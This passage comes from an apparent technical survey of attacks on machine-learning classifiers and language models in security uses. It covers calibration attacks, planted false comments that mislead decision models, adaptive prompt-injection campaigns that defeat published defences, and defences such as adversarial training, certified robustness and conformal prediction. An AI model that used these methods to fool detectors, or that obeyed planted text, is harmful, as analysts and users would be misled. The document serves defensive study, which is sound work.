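Ensembles are open to a similar attack. Ledda and colleagues altered images until the predictions of an ensemble's members agreed, whether or not the answer was right. They also attacked dropout, a method that needs less compute than an ensemble. It randomly switches off parts of one network and measures how much the network's answers vary.

In one test, the researchers mixed 600 images of familiar kinds with 900 of kinds the networks had not learned to classify. Without an attack, the systems tended to reject the unfamiliar images first, as they should. As the researchers altered the unfamiliar images more strongly, the order of rejection worsened until the systems began to reject familiar images first. This attack is a more realistic threat to malware detection than ACE, because the attacker only needs to alter the unfamiliar cases.

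Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more resistant than single networks, and larger ensembles more resistant than small ones, but Ledda and colleagues found ensembles the least robust of the methods they tested. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked the probabilities that the networks gave to their verdicts, whereas Ledda and colleagues directly attacked the disagreement between ensemble members and compared ensembles with dropout and other methods. An ensemble may therefore be more resistant than a single network but still give little protection against an attacker who targets the disagreement between its members.

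In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) extended the idea to four attacks that leave the verdicts unchanged. One raises confidence in every verdict, another lowers it, and a third gives each verdict a random confidence. The fourth, the maximum miscalibration attack, lowers confidence in correct verdicts and raises it in wrong ones, as ACE does.

They also worked out the largest expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) that an attacker could cause this way. Suppose a classifier chooses among K classes and is right for a share q of cases. Its confidence in a correct verdict cannot fall below 1/K without another class overtaking it, so the largest gap for these cases is 1 − 1/K. For wrong verdicts, the largest gap is 1. The maximum is therefore

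q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/K

For a malware detector with two classes and 90% accuracy, this is 0.55. A classifier with 100 classes and the same accuracy could reach 0.99, because its confidence can fall much lower.

The following results are for black-box attacks on a network that recognised German traffic signs with 97% accuracy and returned its probabilities.

| Attack | ECE | Average confidence |
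|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 98.0% |
| Overconfidence | 0.029 | 99.8% |
| Underconfidence | 0.396 | 59.1% |
| Random confidence | 0.399 | 59.9% |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.419 | 59.7% |

The maximum miscalibration attack took 142 queries per image on average. Lowering confidence was easier than raising it. From about 90%, lowering it by ten percentage points took 12 queries on average, while raising it by ten points took 99.

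The overconfidence attack barely changed ECE because the network was already accurate and confident. For a second type of network, the same attack reduced ECE on all three image collections in the study, in one case from 0.064 to 0.043. That network had been underconfident, so higher confidence matched its accuracy better on average. A team that watched only ECE would have thought the system was improving, even though the attack also raised its confidence in wrong verdicts, which is what an attacker trying to avoid review wants.

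These attacks can also escape tools built to detect altered images. On one image collection, a detector was 98% accurate against ordinary evasion attacks but only 50.5% accurate against overconfidence attacks, about the same as guessing. It was 90% accurate against a more powerful version of the overconfidence attack that used full knowledge of the network.

All of these experiments used images. The constraints that make programs harder to alter than images apply to attacks on confidence too.

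### Confidence that language models state in words

An attacker can influence the confidence a language model states in its output by changing the wording of the prompt. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with smaller tests on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. The models answered medical and general-knowledge questions and gave confidence levels with their answers.

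The researchers replaced words with synonyms, introduced typing errors, or swapped and removed words, while trying to preserve the meaning. Some of the methods first deleted each word in turn to find which ones most affected the stated confidence, then altered those. Attackers can do this without access to the model's internal probabilities, so it remains possible when a provider hides them but lets the model state a confidence.

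On Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, random substitutions, swaps and removals lowered the stated confidence for 43% of questions, by an average of 18 percentage points. Averaged over all questions, confidence fell by 7.6 points. The alterations also changed 42% of the originally correct answers, even though the search was designed only to lower confidence. The same method affected GPT-4o less, lowering its confidence for 38% of questions, by an average of 11 points, and changing 13% of its correct answers.

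Obadinma and Zhu also searched for a fixed series of words that would lower a model's confidence on any question. Their search resembled that of Crawford and colleagues but started with random combinations from a list of about 2,000 words related to uncertainty. In the most successful test, the words they found cut Llama-3-8B's average confidence by 29.5 points. Across all tests, the average cut was 10.3 points for Llama-3-8B and 1.6 for GPT-3.5. The researchers added these words to the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, so an attacker who can write only log entries could not use the method in this form.

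The models' confidence was in some ways hard to change. When the researchers deleted words from the questions one by one, average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level, even with most of the text gone. Confidence that changes so little when most of the question is missing is weak evidence that the answer is right.

None of the defences the researchers tried was reliable. Two of them alter a prompt before the model reads it, one by rewording it and the other by making random changes. Both did little to counter the attack and also shifted confidence on prompts that nobody had attacked. In one test, rewording harmless prompts raised average confidence by 25 points. Two filters meant to block suspicious text missed most of the successful attacks in most tests.

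The experiments covered only attacks that lower confidence. Obadinma and Zhu note that attacks could also raise it, but only slightly, because the models were already highly confident. The results are therefore more relevant to flooding reviewers with cases than to hiding mistakes from them. The models tested are old, but newer ones are also vulnerable. In the malware tests by Choi and colleagues, a false cover story made GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 less confident in some verdicts without changing the verdicts themselves.

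### An audit of four fast decision models

Decision models, which return probabilities instead of writing text, were fairly well calibrated in Demir's legal test. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether such models stay calibrated when someone plants a false claim in the material. The audit covered OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, Microsoft Decision-1 and two versions of TypeSafe's Jev.

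The researchers built 1,440 small web pages, each with a few numbers, a comment from an outside person and two to four buttons. The model had to click the button with the correct answer to a calculation. The tasks covered six kinds of calculation at eight levels of difficulty, with 30 tasks for each combination. These were synthetic browser decisions, not security cases, but the pages resemble a security log in that trustworthy records appear beside text an attacker may have written.

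Each page had a clean version and two altered versions that differed only in the comment. One altered comment stated a false result and presented it as verified. The other gave a false meaning for something in the calculation, which would lead to the wrong answer. For example, if the question was whether 2 is greater than 3, the first comment would state that it is, and the second would state that the two figures stood for negative numbers. None of the comments contained instructions.

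The four models averaged 91.0% accuracy on clean pages. On 81.2% of the tasks, at least one of the two comments made the model choose the attacker's answer. Mean expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.026 on clean pages to 0.367 with false results and 0.361 with false meanings.

| Model | Correct on clean pages | Misled by at least one comment | ECE, clean | ECE, false result | ECE, false meaning |
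|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 94.8% | 86.4% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Jev 1.14 | 96.5% | 78.8% | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Luna Decisions | 79.0% | 75.5% | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 93.6% | 84.2% | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

A test with only one kind of comment could have been badly misleading. Jev 1.14 chose the attacker's answer on 19% of the pages where the comment gave a false result, but on 71% of those where it gave a false meaning.

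Being good at the task gave the models no general protection against the two kinds of false comment. False results were more effective on hard calculations, which the models could not easily check, while false meanings were more effective on easy ones, because the models could calculate accurately from the false information.

Li and colleagues designed their attacks only to change the answer, unlike the attacks in ACE, which were designed to manipulate confidence. The models still often gave the wrong answer with high confidence. With false results, Jev 1.13's accuracy fell from 95% to 37%, while its average confidence fell only from 93% to 83%.

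### Why a stricter threshold did not filter out the errors

An operator who worries about manipulation might respond by accepting only very confident verdicts. Li and colleagues counted how many of Jev 1.13's verdicts would pass at two different thresholds:

| Pages | Right, at 0.8 or above | Wrong, at 0.8 or above | Right, at 0.95 or above | Wrong, at 0.95 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,242 | 9 | 1,089 | 2 |
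| False result | 228 | 696 | 20 | 464 |
| False meaning | 114 | 586 | 33 | 317 |

On clean pages, the stricter threshold removed seven of the nine errors. On pages with a false result, it removed 91% of the right verdicts but only a third of the wrong ones, so the share of accepted verdicts that were wrong rose from 75% to 96%.

A threshold filters out errors only if correct answers generally get higher confidence than wrong ones. The planted comments reversed this ranking because they looked like evidence for the wrong answer and against the right one. Among the tasks Jev 1.13 answered correctly on clean pages, a false result lowered the probability of the correct answer in 98.6% of cases. When the model still chose correctly, it was usually less confident than before, so a stricter threshold removed many of these correct verdicts first. The size of the effect varied between models. In six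 of the eight combinations of model and comment, most errors the comment caused had a confidence of at least 0.8.

The problem could be hard to see in overall statistics if attacks are rare. Suppose 1% of 100,000 pages contain a false result and the rates in the table apply. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 would reduce accepted errors from about 1,100 to 460, but errors would fall by 78% on clean pages and only 33% on attacked pages. Attacked pages would then account for 70% of the remaining errors, up from 44%. Those errors may also be the most harmful, since the attacker chose where to cause them.

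### What a little reasoning changed

Li and colleagues first tried adding instructions. Telling the models to ignore all outside information reduced the share of altered pages that produced the attacker's answer from 62% to 10% for Jev 1.13, but the share was still 42% for Luna Decisions. This instruction makes sense only when the trusted records are sufficient. An analyst's assistant can't ignore everything an outsider wrote, because that text is often the evidence in a security log.

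Telling the models to weigh outside claims cautiously against the records made false results less effective on all four models but made false meanings more effective on three. For Jev 1.13, the success rate of false meanings rose from 61% to 67%.

Allowing the model to reason briefly worked much better. GPT-6 Luna, which writes text, has the same base model as Luna Decisions. Li and colleagues compared them on 48 of the tasks, one for each combination of calculation and difficulty, using both altered versions of each page. These are the results with the instruction to be cautious:

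| Version | Correct on altered pages | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Luna Decisions | 38.54% | 0.29 seconds |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68.75% | 1.19 seconds |
| GPT-6 Luna, low reasoning effort | 95.83% | 1.94 seconds |
| GPT-6 Luna, high reasoning effort | 98.96% | 1.87 seconds |

At low effort, the model wrote fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning on average. Slightly more than half of the improvement from 38.54% to 95.83% came from switching to the text-writing version, before any reasoning was added. The cautious instruction also helped, as low-effort reasoning reached only 83.33% without it.

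The sample is small. In the main comparison, Luna Decisions answered 37 out of 96 correctly, and GPT-6 Luna with low effort answered 92 out of 96 correctly. Chance is an unlikely explanation for such a large difference, but four errors are too few to show much about how the reasoning model would fail elsewhere. The comments followed fixed templates, and an attacker who knew that the model would reason could try to write something more persuasive. The tasks also had answers that a model could check by arithmetic. A model can't use arithmetic to check a claim that a manager approved a night-time login, and more reasoning would help only if the model also had access to a reliable record of approvals.

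The comparison measured whether the model's answers were right, but not whether its confidence was calibrated. In Demir's legal test, GPT-6 Luna stated high confidence in many wrong answers. Reasoning may therefore prevent many induced errors without making the remaining ones easier to find.

An extra delay of 1.65 seconds is trivial for an alert that would otherwise wait minutes for an analyst, but it may be too long for a system that must decide whether to let a network connection through. A system could use a fast model for most cases and a reasoning model for the doubtful ones. But if the fast model's own confidence determines which cases are doubtful, an attacker who keeps that confidence high can prevent the second check.

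### When the system's owner creates the uncertainty

The organisation that runs a system can also manipulate its stated confidence. Suppose a border agency uses AI to clear most travellers automatically and sends uncertain cases to a manual check that takes months. If the agency wanted to keep out people from a particular region, it could make the system report low confidence for them. It would never have to reject anyone, and it could present the delays as responsible caution.

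Rabanser showed that an owner can make a model falsely uncertain while keeping its accuracy high. His method, called Mirage, trains the model to be uncertain about a chosen region of inputs. He tested it on images and on tables of personal data, including credit records. Accuracy tests would not expose the manipulation, because the model still tends to rank the right answer first.

A calibration test can expose manipulated confidence. If a model reports 60% confidence for a group of people but is right about them 95% of the time, the low confidence is unjustified. An auditor can look for such gaps by running the model on reference cases with known answers.

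However, the owner might refuse to reveal a valuable model, or might give the auditor a different model from the one that makes the real decisions. Rabanser's proposed solution, Confidential Guardian, combines the calibration test with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a calculation was carried out correctly without revealing the private data behind it. Here the private data is the model, so the auditor can trust the calibration results without seeing how the model works.

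The check can reveal false uncertainty only about the kinds of people included in the reference cases. Even when the affected group is included, an overall average can hide the problem. If the group makes up 2% of the reference cases, a gap of 35 percentage points between the system's confidence and its accuracy for that group adds only 0.007 to the ECE. The auditor therefore has to examine groups or ranges of confidence separately to find the gap.

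## Which defences hold against an attacker who adapts?

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it. Many published defences stop the attacks that existed when their designers tested them but fail against adaptive attackers. Each defence also reduces accuracy, requires more computation or takes up analysts' time, even when nobody attacks.

### Adversarial training

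In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while it is still learning. At each step, the developer searches for small changes that make the current version fail, then adjusts the model to get the altered examples right:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, x is an example with correct answer y, δ is the attacker's change, ε is the largest change allowed, and L is a loss that grows as the answer gets worse. The inner maximisation represents the attacker's choice of δ, and the outer minimisation represents the developer's choice of θ. Because the developer recomputes the attack as the model changes, the model can't rely on memorising a fixed set of attacks. Repeating the attacks greatly increases the computation needed for training.

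Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, examined 23 adversarially trained image networks. The most robust network for small photographs classified 93% of unaltered images correctly, and 71% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 3% of its range. An ordinary network gets almost none right under that attack. On ImageNet, the best network fell from 79% to 60% under changes half as large. The protection is partial and covers only the kind of change used in training, whereas a malware author can make other kinds, such as adding a megabyte of unused data to a file.

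Defences can also have side effects. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) cites evidence that adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered cases and widens the differences in accuracy between classes. In another study it cites, all six defences tested made it easier to find out whether a particular record was in the training data.

Adversarial training also makes a model underconfident. Suppose a file has a true probability z of being malware, and an attacker can shift the model's probability by up to β in either direction. Ledda and colleagues showed that, in an idealised two-class problem, the model then settles on

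α = z − β(2z − 1)

If z is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the model outputs a confidence of 0.82, whereas ordinary training would lead to 0.9. High confidence is risky during training because the attacker can turn it into a heavily penalised mistake. In the experiments, 21 of the 23 networks had lower average confidence than accuracy before any attack. The gap was 27 percentage points for the most robust network, so an operator who reviewed every verdict with confidence below 0.9 would review many correct ones.

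An underconfident model has some margin before an attack makes it overconfident. After an attack that raised confidence, only 9 of the 23 networks were overconfident on average. But a developer who rescaled the confidence scores to correct the original underconfidence would remove much of that margin.

Review depends more on whether doubtful cases still rank below safe ones in confidence. Ledda and colleagues mixed 8,000 familiar images with 800 of kinds the networks had not learned, and altered only the unfamiliar ones to raise confidence. They then measured the probability that an unfamiliar image had higher uncertainty than a familiar one. For five of the six networks tested, it fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. For the sixth it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, so the unfamiliar images usually looked safer than the familiar ones. That network was about average at resisting ordinary evasion, which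 evidently doesn't guarantee that its confidence resists manipulation.

### Certified robustness

Certified robustness replaces a test against known attacks with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the verdict. In randomized smoothing, the most flexible method, the system adds random noise to an input many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common verdict. If one verdict wins by a wide margin, a small change to the input can't shift enough votes to overturn it. The certified radius is

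r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where σ is the amount of noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the winning verdict's share of the votes, p₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The radius is a straight-line distance across all the values in the input. A small colour photograph has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. An attacker who changes all of them equally can change each by about 1.2% of that range before leaving the certified region. Within that region, the verdict stays the same whatever method the attacker uses, except for a small chance that the vote shares were estimated wrongly.

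The system may have to run the model thousands of times per case, though it can do so in parallel. More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote shares but makes the copies harder to classify. Other methods calculate how a change could spread through each layer of the network. They avoid repeated sampling but restrict the network's design and need too much memory for large models.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that such certificates do not yet amount to security, mainly because a certificate shows that a verdict is stable but not that it is correct. A detector that called every file benign would get an unlimited radius for each one. More realistically, an attacker can alter malware until the system calls it benign by a wide margin, and the altered file then receives a certificate. An operator therefore can't tell from a single certified verdict whether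 an attack has already happened.

The distance measure may also fail to match what people see as a small change. A slight rotation barely changes a picture for a person but changes most of its pixel values, which can take it far outside the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search, so operators should show them only to trusted users. More broadly, they worry that people will treat "certified" as a blanket guarantee and neglect other protection.

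Certificates are informative when the true answers are known. Suppose a tester finds that a classifier gets 60 of 100 labelled images right with a certified radius of at least 0.64. No attack within that radius, including one not yet invented, can bring its accuracy on those images below 60%. Adversarial training gives no such guarantee. Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection can still improve security, but they expect the false sense of safety to outweigh that benefit.

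The reply works for comparing two classifiers, but not for deciding whether to trust one suspicious file. Both uses also depend on real attackers staying within the radius. That assumption is reasonable for faint noise in an image but, as with adversarial training, poor for programs. Cullen and colleagues point to newer certificates that count edits instead, which suit programs better.

### Conformal prediction under attack

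Conformal prediction loses its guarantee if an attacker alters new cases after calibration, because the altered cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases.

In the earlier example with 99 calibration files, the set included every answer to which the model gave a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives a malicious file a 35% chance of being malware, the set contains both answers and the file goes to an analyst. If the malware's author alters the file until that probability is 25%, the set contains only "benign". The file's score is no longer equally likely to take any place among the calibration scores, because the author has lowered the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If only 1% of files are malicious, average coverage can fall by at most one percentage point even if every malware author does this, so the operator may not notice.

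Attackers can also make the sets larger. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that does this in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*. It increases the number of answers that score at least as well as the true one, and the attacker doesn't need to know the error rate the defender chose. When the only answers are "benign" and "malicious", a set containing both gives no decision, so this attack fills the review queue.

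One defence, used in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025), is to apply an attack of a chosen strength to every calibration case before computing the threshold. The attacked cases have worse scores, which raises the threshold, so each prediction set includes more answers. If the real attack matches the one used for calibration, the calibration and test cases are exchangeable again and the guarantee holds.

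The defender rarely knows how strong the real attack will be. Qian and Xing therefore accept coverage within a tolerance β of the target, such as 88–92% for a target of 90%. Under their assumptions, the range of attack strengths that keeps coverage within this band has length

β / (‖∇f‖ × g)

where ‖∇f‖ measures how sharply the model's probability responds to a small change in the input, and g is the density of calibration scores near the threshold. A stronger calibration attack moves this range towards stronger real attacks, but the formula gives it the same length. The defender gains protection against strong attacks at the expense of precision against weak ones, for which the sets are larger than necessary. The experiments on image collections broadly supported the theory, but they used an attack that takes only a single step along the gradient. A real attacker can take many steps, or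 use a different method altogether.

A stricter defence calculates the largest effect that any permitted change could have on a score. Suppose no such change can raise a score by more than 0.1. The defender then raises the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8, so the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.2. The altered file, rated 25% likely to be malware, is again undecided and goes to the analyst. Coverage stays at 90% or more against every attack within the limit. The drawback is that all files rated between 20% and 80% likely to be malware are now undecided, instead of only those between 30% and 70%.

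Many versions of this method obtain the bound by smoothing the scores with random noise, which used to take about 10,000 samples per case. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) needed only about 150 on a standard image collection and also produced smaller sets. Another option, presented in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025), is to keep the ordinary small sets and calculate how far their coverage could fall under attacks of each size. An operator could then decide whether the worst case is tolerable before switching to larger sets.

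Studies seem to disagree about whether adversarial training makes the sets larger or smaller. Cresswell cites work where it enlarged them even for unaltered cases, while Qian and Xing found that it made them substantially smaller. The difference probably comes from the test conditions. On unaltered cases, an adversarially trained model is less confident than an ordinary one, so more answers pass the threshold. Under attack, the ordinary model does so badly that only very large sets can reach the target. Adversarial training therefore gives a defender who expects few attacks larger sets most of the time.

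### Rejecting what looks odd

Altered inputs often look unusual to a model, so a system can refuse to judge any case where the model is highly uncertain. Early detectors looked for low confidence. Later ones alter an input in harmless ways, such as flipping or blurring an image, and check whether the verdict changes. A model should still recognise a dog in an ordinary picture after slight blurring, whereas an attacker's carefully tuned alteration may stop working.

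In *AEGIS*, Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026) combined several such measures in a detector for altered images. The detector was 91% accurate at telling unaltered images apart from five kinds of attack, but they had trained it on those same five kinds, so the result shows how well it recognises known attacks. They list adaptive attacks among the remaining risks and note that such attacks can keep confidence high while causing a wrong verdict.

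An attacker who knows about the detector adds a condition to the evasion problem described earlier. The altered file must now also have an oddness score u(x′) below the rejection threshold v:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < t, u(x′) < v and x′ ∈ W

Fewer files meet all these conditions, so the attacker has to search for longer and may have to change the file more. But the attacker can optimise against both scores together, and by 2017 researchers had bypassed ten detectors of altered images in this way. Detection by uncertainty is still useful against attackers who don't know about it or won't make the effort. It also rejects harmless but unusual cases, such as software built with a rare tool.

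### Strategic classification

The defences so far limit how far an attacker can change the input. Strategic classification instead considers what the change costs and what the attacker gains from it. In the basic model, the designer moves first by announcing a rule, and people then respond. A person with features x chooses new features x̂ that maximise

u × 1[β·x̂ ≥ 0] − c(x, x̂)

where β holds the weights in the designer's rule, the bracket equals 1 if the person passes and 0 otherwise, u is the benefit of passing, and c is the cost of the change. People change their features only if this gets them through and costs less than u. The designer anticipates these responses and chooses the rule that makes the fewest mistakes after everyone has responded.

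Suppose a mail service blocks senders with fewer than 50 reputation points. Every legitimate sender has at least 50 and every spammer has fewer. Spammers can buy points for $1 each, and getting through is worth $10 to them. Spammers with more than 40 points will buy their way in. A designer who anticipates this raises the threshold to 60, which no spammer can reach at a profit. Legitimate senders with 50 to 59 points must then buy points too, so they pay part of the cost of keeping spammers out.

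The designer can often do better by giving more weight to features that are hard to fake. In the simple malware detector described earlier, this would mean giving little or no weight to the library functions, which a malware author can list with no effort.

The basic model assumes that costs are known and fixed. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) adds a second period in which costs depend on the first rule in a way the designer can't fully predict. Its example is university admissions. When colleges made standardised tests optional, demand for test preparation fell and spending moved to essay coaching and other activities, which changed what later applicants had to pay to improve each part of an application.

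In the extended model, the designer knows the first-period costs but has only a set of possible second-period costs, and that set depends on the first rule. The designer chooses a first rule that performs well over both periods even if the worst costs in the set occur, then chooses a second rule once the new costs are known. In experiments partly based on admissions data, this approach did somewhat worse in the first period but had lower losses overall. Part of the gain came from influencing the later costs to make gaming the system less worthwhile.

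Nobody tested the model on security attackers, and it uses simple linear rules. The idea still applies to security, because a defence can change the price of the next attack. If a detector trusts programs with valid digital signatures, criminals have a reason to steal signing keys and sell access to them. An estimate of the attack's cost made before the detector's release would then be too high.

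### Adaptive tests of language-model defences

Researchers have tested defences against prompt injection especially hard. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had previously reported attack success rates near zero. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from obtaining harmful answers. The automated attacks proposed a text, scored the result and revised what worked. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

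The failures covered four different approaches:

- **Instructions in the prompt.** Marking the trusted text or repeating the user's task held fixed attacks to success rates as low as 1%. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.
- **Training on examples of attacks.** One model followed 2% of fixed injections but 96% of adaptive ones.
- **Separate detectors.** Three of the four were bypassed more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71%. The attacker could see each detector's confidence score.
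- **Hidden checks.** One defence ran the model a second time on a task the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.

More than 500 people also took part in a competition to break the defences. On a selected group of scenarios, they collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

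The gap between fixed and adaptive tests is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged the highest attack success rate against each of several defences. For one small model, this average rose from 22% with fixed attacks to 42% with adaptive ones.

Newer models are much harder to fool by hand. By autumn 2026, attack texts that had succeeded in a large public competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) then showed in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that a stronger automated attacker could still succeed. They used 16 AI agents that worked in pairs and shared notes and their best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents had up to 320 attempts to make a model take an action unrelated to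 the user's request. The actions were mostly harmless, so a model couldn't pass the test just by recognising something dangerous.

The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt:

| Model under attack | 150 attempts by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 attempts by Gemini 4 Argon | Up to 320 attempts by Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
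| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon would have looked immune if the researchers had used only the weaker attacker, and it would have looked much safer than it was if they had stopped at 150 attempts. A resistance rate therefore means little without the attacker's strength and number of attempts. Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacker could read the model's reasoning, which reduced Gemini 4 Argon's resistance to the weaker attacker from 100% to 92%.

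These tests ran without Google's additional protections outside the model, so complete products may do better. But the tests measured whether a model would follow planted instructions. A cover story about a harmless security product contains no instructions, so a model could do well on these tests and still misjudge malware.

### Protection outside the model

An organisation can also limit what a misled model can do. One approach uses ordinary program code to separate evidence from instructions. The code records where each piece of text came from and blocks any action requested only in untrusted text, no matter how strongly that text influences the model.

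*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) proves that untrusted text cannot authorise an action in its design. Adaptive attackers, including one with full inside knowledge, failed to break this boundary, though they sometimes changed the form of the model's output, for example by turning an answer into a haiku. The proof covers only permission to act, so a false story can still lead to a wrong verdict. The boundary can prevent that verdict from closing an alert or unblocking a file on its own.

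It is less clear how well other systems of this kind withstand attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test in which the attacker knows the rules and may forge the labels that record where text came from, or persuade a person to approve a bad action. It leaves open whether such defences would hold. It also proposes measuring their drawbacks, including tasks the agent can no longer complete and extra requests for human approval.

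Output checks can be very strong when the forbidden result is easy to recognise. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to make models reveal secret text. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in the surrounding software, programmed with the exact text to block, let none of it through in 15,000 attacks. A filter cannot catch a wrong "benign" verdict this way, because the word is the same whether the verdict is right or wrong.

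A wrong verdict is easier to catch if the system consults sources that the attacker doesn't control. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that independent signals are harder to evade than a stronger version of one signal, because the attacker must defeat all of them. Two checks that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but may miss nearly 10% if both rely on the same planted text. Using two different language models doesn't ensure independence, since the text that misled one model in Crawford and colleagues' experiment also misled another.

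A refusal or missing answer can also be evidence of an attack. Suppose one file in 10,000 is malicious, and the model fails to finish its analysis for 5% of malicious files but only 0.1% of harmless ones. A failure is 50 times as common among malicious files, so it raises the chance that a file is malicious from 0.01% to about 0.5%. With the costs used earlier, where a review costs 5 and a miss 10,000, any file with more than a 0.05% chance of being malicious is worth reviewing. A system that treated the failure as "nothing found" would clear the file without review.

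Running such files in an isolated environment first would help keep them from filling the review queue, because planted text has no effect on a tool that only records what a program does.

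## Do explanations reveal wrong or manipulated verdicts?

An analyst deciding whether to accept a single verdict needs an explanation that points to evidence worth checking. A developer looking for a flaw in the model needs an accurate account of how it works, even if an analyst could not understand it. An officer who has to justify a strike needs an accurate account that also includes everything important and gives the same reasons in similar cases. In *Explainable AI* (2021), researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory who work on detecting nuclear weapons programmes already wanted explanations so that experts could check a system's conclusions and correct for gaps in its sparse training data.

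### Four qualities and their tests

The simple malware detector from the discussion of evasion, z = 3k + 2e − 0.5b − 1, can illustrate the tests. It gave a raw score of 3, or a 95% probability of malware, to a program that records keystrokes (k = 1), encrypts its contents (e = 1) and lists two common library functions (b = 2).

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the verdict. The test is to delete the features listed in the explanation and see whether the verdict changes. Removing the keystroke recording and the encryption lowers the probability of malware to 12%, so an explanation that listed those two would pass. Removing the library functions raises it to 98%, so an explanation that attributed the alarm to them would fail.

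Completeness is how fully an explanation covers what affected the verdict. When a method gives each feature a number, the numbers should add up to the difference between the file's score and that of a reference case. Here the contributions of 3, 2 and −1 add up to 4, which is the difference between the file's score of 3 and the −1 that a program with none of these features would get. If an explanation left out the library functions, its numbers would add up to 5, a sign that something was missing.

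Stability means that the same case, or a nearly identical one, gets the same explanation. A tester can run the explanation method twice on the same case, or make small changes to the case that don't change the verdict, as *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) does for intrusion detection. The tester then compares the most important features from each run. If each run lists five features and three appear in both lists, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43, because the two lists contain seven different features.

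Plausibility is whether people find an explanation coherent and understandable. Testers can measure it by asking experts to rate the explanation, or by comparing the features named in the explanation with the known signs of an attack. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes plausibility from utility, which is whether the explanation helps someone achieve a goal such as deciding more accurately. Measuring utility requires an experiment with users.

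An explanation can have one of these qualities without the others. A method that attributed every alarm to encryption would be perfectly stable but often wrong. The explanations for the image model's "curtains" verdicts on spectrograms were sometimes plausible.

A faithful explanation can expose a manipulated verdict. When the malware's author evades the detector by listing seven more library functions, the contributions become 3 for keystroke recording, 2 for encryption and −4.5 for library functions. An analyst can see that the program records keystrokes and that the detector cleared it only because it lists common library functions, which any author can add.

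### How feature attribution works

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number that measures its influence on the verdict. Real detectors are rarely as simple as the formula above, so attribution methods estimate these numbers. The two best-known methods date from 2016 and 2017.

LIME creates many altered copies of a case, collects the model's score for each and fits a simple formula to the scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, so LIME describes an approximation of the model. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) stresses the need to know how closely the approximation matches the model near the original case.

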